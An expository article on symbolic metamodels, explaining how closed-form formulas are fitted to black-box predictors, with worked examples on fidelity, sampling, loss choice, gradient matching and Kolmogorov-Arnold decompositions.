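# Symbolic metamodels: approximating black-box predictors with closed-form expressions

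## What a symbolic metamodel is and what it is for

A symbolic metamodel is a short mathematical formula fitted to the outputs of a trained machine-learning model, so that people can read, differentiate and check what the model computes. The name comes from Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, who describe the idea as "a model of a model". They illustrate it with a neural network that predicts a person's risk of cardiovascular disease from two features, age ($x_1$) and blood pressure ($x_2$), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network is a pile of numerical weights, and a clinician could study them for a week without learning how blood pressure affects the prediction. The metamodel that stands in for it is one line:

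$$g(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2\left(1-x_2e^{-x_1}\right)$$

This formula can be examined with school calculus. The predicted risk is zero when either feature is at the bottom of its scale, and otherwise it rises with age. The slope of $g$ in $x_2$, blood pressure, is $x_1(1-2x_2e^{-x_1})$, which turns negative once $x_2$ exceeds $e^{x_1}/2$. For a young person at $x_1=0.2$, this happens at about $x_2=0.61$, and the predicted risk then falls from 0.061 to 0.036 as blood pressure rises to its maximum. No cardiologist would expect that. The example is stylised and has no medical implications, but if a real risk model behaved this way, differentiating the formula would reveal the problem, which nobody would find by reading the model's weights.

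### Black boxes, surrogates and fidelity

In this literature, a black box is a trained predictor $f$ whose output we can see for any input but whose inner workings are unknown or unreadable. A query consists of submitting an input and recording the output, and someone who can do only that has query access. This situation is common. Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* that many commercial clinical models offer only an interface that returns predictions.

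A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to another model, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a linear equation with few terms. A symbolic metamodel is a surrogate in the form of a formula. Surrogates are attractive because users can reason with them directly instead of querying the original model, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Symbolic metamodels are global by design, meaning that they cover all inputs. A local surrogate covers only the surroundings of a single input, such as one patient, and may be useless a short distance away. A global surrogate can smooth over regions where the black box behaves differently, a risk that *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) raises.

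Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the truth, such as who really fell ill. The two can easily differ. Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a neural network and grows a decision tree to imitate its outputs. On heart-disease data, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the tree 81.8%, and the tree agreed with the network on 94.1%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree matched the truth slightly more often (87.6%) than it matched the network (85.7%).

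For models that output numbers, two measures of fidelity recur. Mean squared error is the average of $(g(x)-f(x))^2$ over a set of test inputs. $R^2$ puts that error on a common scale by comparing it with how much the black box varies in the first place:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\left(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i\left(f(x_i)-\bar f\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average output of the black box over the same inputs. A perfect copy scores 1, a surrogate no better than the constant $\bar f$ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. With true labels in place of $f(x_i)$, the same formulas measure accuracy instead of agreement with the black box, so the two are easy to confuse. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (2020), a later paper on symbolic models, avoids this by separately reporting how well the black box matches the labels, how well the formula matches the black box, and how well the formula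 matches the labels.

The distinction between fidelity and accuracy matters because a surrogate can have a high $R^2$ against the black box and still predict poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found several that tracked their network closely yet predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. This may happen because most of the variation in a network's output follows patterns that any simple model would pick up, while the network's whole advantage comes from the few percent that the surrogate misses. Explaining the black box therefore requires fidelity, but anyone who plans to use the formula in its place also needs to check accuracy.

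### The formal problem

Alaa and van der Schaar assume query access to $f$ and rescale the $d$ features so that the input space $\mathcal X$ is the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. They then choose a class $\mathcal G$ of expressions that the intended readers can understand, and look for the member of that class closest to the black box:

$$g^{*}=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\int_{\mathcal X}\left(g(x)-f(x)\right)^2dx$$

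The integral is the mean squared error over the whole cube, with equal weight on every point. It doesn't use the true labels, so a metamodel that matches the black box exactly, mistakes included, is a perfect solution. It also doesn't favor short expressions, so the choice of $\mathcal G$ has to limit their length, though other formulations add an explicit penalty for size. If the black box is already readable, as a linear regression is, the best metamodel is $f$ itself.

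How well a metamodel represents the black box depends heavily on $\mathcal G$. Suppose the black box computes exactly the cardiovascular formula above and $\mathcal G$ contains only multiples of $x_1x_2$. The best member is then about $0.64\,x_1x_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.0017 and an $R^2$ of 0.92. Despite the high $R^2$, this function rises with blood pressure everywhere, so it doesn't reproduce the odd bend. For the young person with maximal blood pressure, it gives a risk of 0.13, while the black box gives 0.036.

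### Classes of expressions and the meaning of "closed form"

Alaa and van der Schaar consider four classes, each of which contains the one before it.

| Class | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Sums, differences and products of features and constants | $x_1^2+3x_1x_2$ |
| Algebraic | Division and roots | $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ |
| Closed-form | Exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions | $x_1x_2(1-x_2e^{-x_1})$ |
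| Analytic | Special functions such as Bessel functions; convergent infinite series | $J_0(10x)$ |

The right class of expressions $\mathcal G$ depends on the reader. The paper suggests that Bessel functions (which describe the vibrations of a drumhead, among other things) count as interpretable in experimental physics, so $\mathcal G$ can be the analytic expressions there. In medicine, one might prefer to allow only algebraic expressions. The paper's own cardiovascular formula contains an exponential, so it isn't algebraic, and its breast-cancer prognosis experiment allowed all closed-form expressions.

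The border between closed-form and analytic expressions is a convention. A closed-form expression is a finite formula built from arithmetic operations and an accepted list of functions, but mathematicians have never settled which functions belong on the list. Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, call the notion "community-varying and epoch-dependent". Chow's *What is a closed-form number?* introduces the question with the equation $x+e^x=0$. It has exactly one real solution, which Chow conjectures cannot be written as a finite combination of rational numbers, arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. The solution can be written as $-W(1)$, where $W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(x)e^{W(x)}=x$. A high-school student would reject that as an answer, but Borwein and Crandall regard $W(1)$ as a splendid closed form and note that the algebra programs Maple and Mathematica have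 $W$ built in.

The list of allowed functions can also be very short. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, started from 36 constants, variables, functions and operations of a scientific calculator and showed that one operation, $\operatorname{eml}(x,y)=e^x-\ln y$, together with the number 1, generates all the rest. The resulting formulas can be long. For example, $\ln x$ becomes $\operatorname{eml}(1,\operatorname{eml}(\operatorname{eml}(1,x),1))$, which is correct but unreadable. So a closed-form expression isn't necessarily clear, and its size depends on which functions count as single symbols, so anyone who reports a symbolic metamodel has to state the list.

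### Where the idea comes from

The word "metamodel" is much older than the neural networks people now apply it to. Barton's *Tutorial: Metamodeling for Simulation* (2022) traces it to Robert Blanning in 1974 and credits Jack Kleijnen with making it popular. The black boxes then were computer simulations of queues and inventories, which were slow to run and hard to analyse. Kleijnen's 1975 note, *A Comment on Blanning's "Metamodel for Sensitivity Analysis"*, proposed fitting a linear regression to the simulation's results to measure how strongly each input affects an output such as mean waiting time.

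Fixing the shape of the formula in advance has a drawback, as Barton's own example shows. He simulates a single queue in which one customer arrives per unit of time on average, and fits formulas for the average wait as a function of the mean service time $x$, between 0.7 and 0.95. The best straight line is $-44.19+61.42x$, which predicts a negative wait at $x=0.7$. The best quadratic, $269.9-708.3x+466.5x^2$, predicts shorter waits as the mean service time rises from 0.70 to about 0.76. A cubic fits the data better but still doesn't rise steadily. Queueing theory gives the exact long-run average wait as $x^2/(1-x)$, a short expression that involves a division and that no polynomial equals.

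Symbolic regression searches for a formula's shape as well as its coefficients. Makke and Chawla (2023), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, illustrate this with the force between two charged particles. Linear regression would model the force as a weighted sum of the charges $q_1$ and $q_2$ and the distance $r$, and could adjust only the weights. Symbolic regression searches over combinations of operations and functions from a library, and ideally returns Coulomb's law, $kq_1q_2/r^2$. Programs usually store each candidate formula as an expression tree, with features and constants as the leaves and operations at the internal nodes. The cardiovascular formula's tree has eleven nodes: five leaves, three multiplications, a subtraction, an exponential and a change of sign.

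According to Makke and Chawla, the program BACON rediscovered versions of several physical laws this way in the late 1970s, and John Koza later proposed searching with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines a population of formulas and keeps the fittest. The best-known success is Schmidt and Lipson's *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009). They filmed oscillators and pendulums and ran a genetic search on the tracked positions and velocities. Among other results, the search recovered the energy equation of a chaotic double pendulum after 30 to 40 hours of computation.

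Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their algorithm did this without prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed that claim in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They proved that, for systems with more than two variables, the published scoring rule gives every candidate formula the same score. They argued that the algorithm must have used a different rule, one that already included a consequence of Hamilton's equations or of Newton's second law. If they are right, the claim about prior knowledge is wrong, though the equations the algorithm found still stand. The same concern applies to metamodels, because the formulas a search finds depend on its scoring rule and its library.

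Symbolic metamodelling applies symbolic regression to a black box's predictions instead of experimental data. For example, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of how to combine the answers of several language models, trained a small neural network and then ran symbolic regression on the network's predictions for 196 items, using the true answers only afterwards to score the formulas. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) gives two reasons for fitting the black box instead of the original data. First, the user may have been given a particular model and want to know why it works. Second, the user can query a black box as many times as they like, at any inputs, whereas a data set is finite.

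In 2019, Alaa and van der Schaar introduced the name and a different way to search. They replaced the genetic population with Meijer G-functions, a family that reduces to many familiar functions at particular parameter values, so ordinary gradient descent can tune the shape of the formula.

### Who wants a formula

Many models need no explanation. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, give mail sorting and film recommendation as examples of familiar problems where mistakes do little harm. The demand for formulas comes from other kinds of problems.

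Alaa and van der Schaar mainly have clinicians in mind as users. They cite American Joint Committee on Cancer criteria as requiring prognostic models to be transparent equations, and they hope to turn black boxes into "risk equations that can be written on a piece of paper". *Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models* (2021) used the method as a global surrogate for a model of COVID-19 prognosis.

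Scientists want a formula for a different purpose, to use in further calculations. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) argues for the technique in physics because an equation can be manipulated algebraically in ways that a neural network can't. The software package *SymTorch* (2026) fits formulas to individual components of neural networks, and its developers report recovering known force laws from networks trained on physical systems.

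Finally, auditors want to find faults in models they did not build. Liu and Yang gave the language model GPT-6 Astra query-only access to 32 models of stroke outcome, most of which had a deliberately planted flaw. For each model, it wrote a formula using linear terms, products of two features and terms that switch on above a threshold. These formulas matched the models' outputs (on the log-odds scale) with a mean $R^2$ of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler formula specified by an analyst. So query access is enough to produce a faithful formula, at least for models with 25 clinical inputs. But the median formula had 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's. A program can check a formula that long, and an auditor can go through it term by term, but it is too long to give a clinician on a single piece of paper.

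Alaa and van der Schaar recommend the method for models with a small to moderate number of features whose physical meaning is of primary interest. Their experiments use four test functions of a single feature, three synthetic data sets with ten features each, and a breast-cancer model with five features (age, number of affected lymph nodes, tumour size, tumour grade and oestrogen-receptor status). *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* lists high-dimensional input as something symbolic metamodels cannot handle. An image classifier is unsuitable both because it has many thousands of inputs and because even a perfect formula in the brightness of individual pixels would not help a reader understand it.

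## Choosing what to match and where to sample

### Whether to go through the model at all

In 2019, a NeurIPS reviewer of Alaa and van der Schaar's paper asked why the method should be restricted to machine-learned functions, and why the formula should not be trained on the raw data.

A formula fitted to patient records describes the patients, so it may differ from the hospital's model exactly where that model is wrong. The records may also be unavailable, for instance for privacy reasons, as *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* points out, but the model can be queried without them.

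Fitting the formula to the black box's outputs instead of the recorded outcomes also avoids the noise in those outcomes. Suppose that patients with a certain combination of features have a 30% risk of dying within five years. Each record shows only whether one patient died, so it takes about 84 such patients to estimate the risk with a standard error of 0.05. The black box returns its own estimate in one query, without noise, even for combinations that appear in no record. But if it puts the risk at 20%, the formula will reproduce the error, and further queries won't reveal it.

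Fitting a formula directly to the data makes more sense when the model itself doesn't matter, for example when a physicist wants the law behind a set of measurements. Even then, distilling a network sometimes finds a formula that direct search misses, though this depends on the network. *Teaching the Teacher* (2025) tested distillation on 20 regression data sets with 50 trials each, and concluded that ordinary networks are too "spiky" to distill well, while direct symbolic regression is often too inaccurate. Networks trained with a penalty on abrupt changes in their output led to more accurate formulas than ordinary networks did ($p<10^{-6}$). Adding the penalty changes the model, so a physicist can use it but an auditor who has to explain a model already in use cannot. If a formula is needed only for prediction, it makes sense to fit one both ways and compare them on the true labels, since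 some of Eshbaugh's surrogates did worse than linear models trained directly.

### Where to query the model

Alaa and van der Schaar's algorithm draws its query points uniformly from the unit cube, which matches the equal weighting in their loss. *Learning outside the Black-Box* instead weights the squared error by the distribution of the features, so common kinds of input count more. The difference can be large when features are correlated.

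Suppose the two features are blood-pressure readings taken a few minutes apart, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and that in real patients they always differ by less than 0.1. Real cases then lie in a diagonal band across the unit square. The two triangles outside the band have legs of length 0.9 and a combined area of $0.9^2=0.81$, so 81% of uniform samples fall where there are no patients.

The black box had no training data outside the band, so its outputs there are extrapolation, and the formula may need extra terms just to reproduce them. The average error over the square is also a poor measure of the error for real patients. A mean squared error of 0.002 over the square corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, but if all of that error lies inside the band, the typical error for a real patient is about 0.10. With ten features that form five such pairs, only about one uniform sample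 in 4,000 would resemble a real patient.

Sampling only realistic cases has the opposite weakness, because it can't separate features that always move together. Suppose the black box returns the first reading, $f=x_1$. The formula $g=x_2$ uses the wrong reading, yet its $R^2$ is 0.96 on points spread evenly over the band, compared with $-1$ over the whole square. Realistic samples are right for checking whether the formula reproduces the predictions that patients will receive. Queries outside the band are needed to separate the two readings and to find out what happens when someone mistypes one.

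Crabbe, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary Material for Learning outside the Black-Box*, describe a compromise called mixup. Given $N$ training points, they draw $N$ random pairs $(x^A,x^B)$ and query the black box at

$$\tilde x=\lambda x^A+(1-\lambda)x^B,\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Beta}(0.2,\,0.2)$$

About two thirds of draws from the Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so most of the new points are close to a real case, and the rest are spread along the line between two cases. In the blood-pressure example, every mixed point stays inside the band, because the band contains the straight line between any two of its points. But if the patients form two separate groups, some mixed points fall into the gap between them. Mixing can also give a yes-or-no feature, such as oestrogen-receptor status, a value like 0.3 that no patient can have.

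Crabbe and colleagues avoid data unconnected to the training set for the reason just given. They also avoid the training points, because a formula fitted there might become another predictor of the labels instead of an explanation of the black box. This second reason is less convincing as stated, since the formula would still be fitted to the black box's outputs and not to the labels. But an overfitted network nearly reproduces its training labels, including their noise, so its outputs at those points may reveal little about how it behaves between them.

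Real data can be patchy. In *Probabilistic Symbolic-Distillation Model of Droplet Collision for Spray Simulation*, Xu, Yang and Zhang (2026) used 38,762 recorded droplet collisions, each described by five numbers. Three of these numbers fall into narrow bands, because each laboratory used a particular liquid, size ratio or gas pressure. They fitted their formulas to a tree ensemble's predictions for the recorded collisions, so the formulas interpolate between the bands. Three of the eight possible outcomes have no data at high pressure, so the formulas for those outcomes extrapolate there. More queries to the tree ensemble wouldn't help, because it has no data there either.

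Local surrogates need another scheme. LIME fits a linear model to random perturbations of a single input, and SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* extends it to fit a formula instead. On eight benchmarks, *SymTorch* reports better predictive scores for the formula than for LIME's linear model.

### Which output to match, and how to score the match

Most classifiers compute a score $s$ that can be any real number, then convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score is the log-odds, $s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so anyone who can query the probability can also calculate the score. The classifier assigns a class label by comparing the probability with a threshold.

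The label is the worst of the three targets because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. It also jumps at the threshold, which a continuous formula can't do. *Learning outside the Black-Box*, whose formulas are continuous, therefore suggests replacing decisions with probabilities, though it notes that a client who expects "Buy" or "Sell" may not want a probability of each. The choice between the probability and the score depends on which mistakes matter more, for example whether it is worse for the formula to give 0.001 where the black box gives 0.01, or 0.5 where the black box gives 0.6.

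| Loss | 0.01 becomes 0.001 | 0.6 becomes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in probability | 0.00008 | 0.010 |
| Cross-entropy above its minimum | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Squared error in log-odds | 5.3 | 0.16 |

Squared error in probability gives almost no weight to the first mistake, although the formula understates the risk tenfold. Squared error in log-odds makes it by far the worse of the two. Cross-entropy, $-f\ln g-(1-f)\ln(1-g)$, is the usual loss for training classifiers and falls in between. Log-odds would probably suit a screening programme for a rare disease, while a clinician deciding about cases near 50% would do better with probability.

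Xu and colleagues used both probabilities and log-odds. For the four outcomes with widely spread probabilities, they fitted the probability directly. For the other four, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, so a formula that returned zero everywhere would have scored well. They fitted the log-odds for two of these. For the last two, which occur only in small regions, they multiplied a formula that locates the region by one that gives the probability inside it. Finally, they rescaled the eight results to sum to 1, using 16 coefficients tuned on the observed collisions rather than on the tree ensemble, so the result is, strictly speaking, no longer a pure metamodel.

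The formulas reached an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of positives and the share of negatives classified correctly) of 0.918 over the eight outcomes. This is accuracy against the observed outcomes, not fidelity, and it covers the whole database, including the collisions used to tune the coefficients. Using probabilities helped most where two outcomes overlap. The new formulas had a balanced accuracy of 0.933 in distinguishing droplets that merge from droplets that merge briefly and spring apart, compared with 0.620 for the best older formula, which draws a sharp line between the two outcomes.

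Sometimes neither squared error nor cross-entropy measures how well a formula serves its purpose. Fernandez and Li (2026), in *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods*, studied a model of how people choose between two options. In the model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. Four parameters describe the person, including the speed of the build-up ($v$) and the distance to the boundaries ($a$). Psychologists estimate these parameters by finding the values that make the person's recorded choices and response times most likely. Fernandez and Li wanted a formula to replace a neural network trained to compute this likelihood.

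They first fitted formulas to the network's log-likelihood by squared error. One formula looked good, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.98 between true and estimated parameters across 60 simulated people, but many of its estimates were at the ends of the allowed range, for $a$ in 53% of people and for the starting point in 85%. They then added a penalty for poor parameter recovery to the loss. For each candidate formula, the search varied one parameter at a time over a grid, found the value with the highest log-likelihood under the formula, and checked how well these values tracked the true ones. One resulting formula recovered all four parameters, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 and few estimates at the ends. Its squared error against the network was 1.05, about twice the median of the 3,371 formulas in the study. It was a better replacement for the network despite being less faithful by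 the usual measure, though someone auditing the network itself would have less reason to accept the larger error.

### Matching gradients instead of outputs

Even the log-odds may be more complicated than the rule the network uses to classify. A network that classifies points by whether $x_1^2+2x_2^2$ exceeds 1 need not output that expression. It could output the expression's cube, or some irregular increasing function of it, and a formula that matched the output would have to reproduce all the irregularities. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) proposes a way to remove them.

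Let $f$ be the network's score before the sigmoid, and suppose that $f(x)=\varphi(g(x))$, where $g$ is a readable formula and $\varphi$ is an unknown increasing function of one variable. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla f(x)=\varphi'(g(x))\,\nabla g(x)$$

The factor $\varphi'(g(x))$ is a single number at each point, so it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. Dividing each gradient by its length removes $\varphi$ altogether:

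$$\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}=\frac{\nabla g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}$$

For example, the function $g=x_1^2+2x_2^2$ has gradient $(2x_1,\,4x_2)$, which is $(1.2,\,1.6)$ at the point $(0.6,\,0.4)$. Dividing by its length, 2, gives the unit gradient $(0.6,\,0.8)$. If the network computes $f=5g^3$, its gradient at that point is about $(8.3,\,11.1)$, which has the same unit gradient.

The equation requires $\varphi'$ to be positive everywhere. Wetzel requires only that $\varphi$ be invertible, which isn't quite enough. For example, $\varphi(t)=t^3$ is invertible, but its slope is zero at $t=0$, so $f$ has no gradient direction where $g=0$. If $\varphi'$ is negative everywhere, the two unit gradients point in opposite directions, but this is harmless in practice because the search can return $-g$.

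The method also relies on the converse, that a formula with matching unit gradients is the $g$ inside $f$. Here Wetzel assumes that the data fill a compact, simply connected region, roughly one that is bounded, in one piece and without holes. This isn't enough either, as a U-shaped region shows. Suppose $g$ is the height $y$, and $f=y$ everywhere except in the upper part of the right arm, above $y=1$, where $f=y+(y-1)^2$. Both gradients point straight up everywhere, but at height 2, $f$ is 2 in the left arm and 3 in the right, so it isn't a function of $g$. The converse holds if the gradients are never zero, the region is connected, and the points with any given value of $g$ form a connected set. A data set of children and adults with nobody in between would break the second condition, so a formula could match every unit gradient and still rank children against adults incorrectly.

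Wetzel trains a classifier and removes its final sigmoid, which is so flat where its output is near 0 or 1 that the gradients become numerically unreliable. In theory the sigmoid could stay, since it is increasing and so doesn't change the gradients' directions. He then computes unit gradients at the data points, leaving out those where the predicted probability is below 0.0001 or above 0.9999. Finally, he uses a genetic search to look for a formula $T$ whose unit gradients are closest to the network's. The loss at each point is the squared distance between the two unit vectors, which equals $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Wetzel gets the gradients directly from the network, but someone with only query access could estimate them by changing each feature slightly, using about two queries per feature at each point, provided the black box doesn't round its outputs.

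He tested the method on artificial data sets of 10,000 points with 1% noise, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. For comparison, he ran the same search program directly on the class labels.

| True rule | Closest formula found from gradients | Direct search on labels |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2+2x_2^2>1$ | $x_1^2+2x_2^2$ | Exact |
| $x_1^2+3x_1x_2+2x_2^2>5$ | $x_1^2+2.81x_1x_2+1.97x_2^2$ (after squaring) | Failed |
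| $x_1^2+\sin(x_2+x_3)>1$ | $x_1^2+\sin(x_2+x_3)$ | Exact |
| $e^{x_1-x_2}-\pi x_3>1$ | $e^{x_1-x_2}-3.125x_3$ (after squaring) | Exact |
| $x_1e^{-(x_2^2+x_3^2)/2}>\frac15$ | $x_1e^{-0.479(x_2^2+x_3^2)}$ | Failed |
| $\frac{x_1x_2}{u^2+v^2}>1$, where $u=x_3-x_4$ and $v=x_5-x_6$ | $x_1x_2-u^2-v^2$ | Failed |

Wetzel counts four exact forms and two very good approximations, compared with three successes for direct search. One likely reason is that every point supplies a gradient direction, whereas direct search gets an error signal only from points that violate the boundary.

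The score slightly overstates the method's success. The search returns a list of formulas of increasing size, and the table shows the one closest to the true rule, which a user wouldn't know in a real application. For the fifth rule, the longer formulas were barely better than the shorter ones, so a user could easily have picked the wrong one. For the second and fourth rules, Wetzel had to square and rescale the formula by hand, and squaring is an increasing function only where the formula is positive.

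The sixth formula, on the other hand, gives the right boundary, although Wetzel describes it as a failure to learn the division. A ratio of positive numbers exceeds 1 exactly when the numerator minus the denominator exceeds 0. The labels contain no information about how the score should vary away from the boundary, and the network may well have learned something closer to the difference than to the ratio.

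The method finds $g$ but not $\varphi$ or the threshold. Finding these afterwards is a one-variable problem, since both can be read from a plot of $f$ against $g$. The same two steps could simplify ordinary regression. For a black box that computes $a/(e^{bx_1+c\sin(dx_2)}+1)$, one would first find $z=x_1+\frac cb\sin(dx_2)$ from the gradients and then fit a function of $z$ alone. The method is useless with only one feature, because every unit gradient is then $+1$ or $-1$.

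A seventh experiment supports Wetzel's warning that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (Patel and Wetzel, 2024) extends the method to individual neurons inside a network.

### Black boxes with jumps

Gradient matching fails on decision trees and on sums of trees. Both divide the inputs into boxes and give the same output throughout each box, so their gradients are zero inside the boxes and undefined at the edges.

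One can still match the outputs, but a continuous formula has to pass through every value between the two sides of a jump, so somewhere near the jump its error is at least half the jump's height. For a black box with one feature that outputs 0 below $x=0.5$ and 1 above it, the best straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.75 and the best fifth-degree polynomial has 0.90. A steep sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-100(x-0.5)})$, reaches 0.98 with a single term. So the difficulty depends on whether the allowed functions include one shaped like a step, and a model with many large jumps in different places would need many such terms.

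*Learning outside the Black-Box* warns that its continuous formulas may not suit tree-based models, and it tests them only on neural networks and support vector machines. But Alaa and van der Schaar's breast-cancer black box was an XGBoost tree ensemble, and Xu and colleagues distilled an ensemble with about 16,000 trees. Large ensembles can be easier to approximate than single trees because their jumps are often small. A staircase that climbs from 0 to 1 in 100 equal steps differs from a straight line by about 0.003 on average. Xu and colleagues also averaged ten ensembles, each trained on a different 80% sample of the data, to make the predictions less dependent on the sample. This averaging also breaks up large jumps wherever the ensembles' thresholds differ slightly.

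Where a large jump remains, it may be the most important thing to know about the model. If the predicted risk jumps at age 50, a smooth formula will show a gradual rise through the late forties and early fifties, and a clinician reading it would not learn that the prediction changes abruptly at 50. A formula with terms that switch on above a threshold, like Liu and Yang's, can show the jump.

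## Splitting a function of many features into functions of one

Finding a formula for a function of one feature is fairly manageable, because one can plot it and compare its shape with those of familiar functions. The Meijer G-functions that Alaa and van der Schaar use also take a single number as input. But a prognosis model takes five or ten features, so the method first needs a way to build a function of many features out of functions of one.

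### Kolmogorov's theorem

For some functions this is easy. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a product, $xy=e^{\ln x+\ln y}$, which needs only two logarithms, an addition and an exponential. In 1957, Andrey Kolmogorov proved that something similar is possible for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\sum_{q=0}^{2d}\Phi_q\left(\sum_{p=1}^{d}\phi_{q,p}(x_p)\right)$$

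The inner functions $\phi_{q,p}$ each take one feature, and the outer functions $\Phi_q$ each take a sum of inner functions. All of them are continuous functions of one variable, and the formula is exact. It uses $(2d+1)(d+1)$ functions in total, which is 15 for two features and 231 for ten. The inner functions can be the same for every $f$, so only the outer functions need to depend on $f$.

This decomposition is appealing for building a metamodel. If each one-variable function had a short expression, the whole sum would be a formula for the black box, and nobody would have to guess in advance which features interact.

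Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited*, gives a simpler construction that shows the drawback. In decimal digits, it interleaves the feature values 0.12 and 0.34 to get 0.1324. This is the sum of 0.1020, which depends only on the first feature, and 0.0304, which depends only on the second. The interleaved number determines both feature values, so a single outer function $g$ can return the right output for each such number, for example $g(0.1324)=f(0.12,\,0.34)$.

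The outer function $g$ is then little more than a lookup table. Suppose the black box returns the first feature, $f=x_1$. The code 0.5099 stands for $x_1=0.59$, while the code 0.51 stands for $x_1=0.50$. So $g$ jumps from about 0.6 down to 0.5 at 0.51, and it has similar jumps throughout its domain, even though $f$ is such a simple function.

Kolmogorov avoided the jumps by using $2d+1$ imperfect codes instead of a perfect one. *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (Kurkova, 1991) explains that each inner function resembles a staircase whose steps are joined by short slopes. The steps divide the cube into small boxes with gaps between them, and an outer function can give the right value inside the boxes but not in the gaps. Shifting the staircases moves the gaps. At any point, each of the $d$ coordinates falls in a gap in at most one of the shifted versions, so at least $d+1$ of the $2d+1$ versions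 give the right value. To make the formula exact, Kolmogorov repeatedly replaced the steps with smaller ones, which gives the inner functions fractal graphs.

### The objection and the first reply

Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, rejected the theorem as a basis for neural networks. Their main objections, as Kurkova summarises them, were that the inner functions are highly non-smooth and that the outer functions depend on $f$ in a way that no fixed set of parameters can describe. Both objections are even stronger for metamodels, since inner functions shaped like fractal staircases can't be written as short expressions.

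Kurkova replied that networks only have to approximate functions. If one stops refining the staircases after finitely many rounds, ordinary networks can approximate both the inner and the outer functions as closely as desired. This answers the objections in principle, but the networks are enormous. She estimated that the larger of the two main layers needs $m^2(m+1)^d$ units, where $m$ grows as the permitted error shrinks. With $d=10$ features and $m=21$, that is more than $10^{16}$ units.

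Smoother inner functions would help, but their smoothness is limited. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), Vitushkin and Henkin proved that no set of inner functions that works for every $f$ can be continuously differentiable. The functions can at best be Lipschitz continuous, so the slope between any two points stays within fixed bounds, but they can still have kinks.

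Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2-Smoothness*, gave up exactness to obtain inner and outer functions that are twice continuously differentiable. With $N$ outer functions, the error for a Lipschitz $f$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, whatever the number of features. A reader would still learn nothing about the black box from such a formula, because the smooth functions only encode the features in a single number. Each feature enters the sum with a weight roughly $N$ times that of the previous one. With ten features and 100 outer functions, the smallest weight is about $10^{-18}$, which is too small to change a sum close to 1 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic.

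### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

These results all concern inner functions that must work for every $f$. A metamodel has to describe only one black box, which may have a much nicer decomposition of its own, as the product $xy$ does.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) made essentially this reply to the old objection in *KAN*. They argue that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and combine only a few variables at a time. They also see no reason to stop at one layer of inner functions and one of outer functions, so their Kolmogorov-Arnold network can have any number of layers. Each connection carries its own function of one variable, stored as a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces), and the nodes only add their inputs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Liu's first prototypes had two layers and performed poorly,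 until Max Tegmark suggested adding more.

Their example of why depth helps is

$$f=e^{u+v},\qquad u=\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2),\qquad v=\sin(x_3^2+x_4^2)$$

A three-layer network can square four features, add the squares in pairs, apply a sine to each sum, add the results and apply an exponential. This takes seven smooth, familiar functions, whereas Kolmogorov's formula takes 45 for four features. Liu and colleagues suspect that no two-layer version with smooth functions exists.

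They also proved that if $f$ has a decomposition into functions that are four times continuously differentiable, cubic splines with $G$ intervals approximate $f$ with an error of at most $C/G^4$. Doubling the number of intervals cuts this bound by a factor of 16, however many features there are. But the constant $C$ depends on the decomposition and may grow with the number of features, and the theorem assumes that a smooth decomposition exists.

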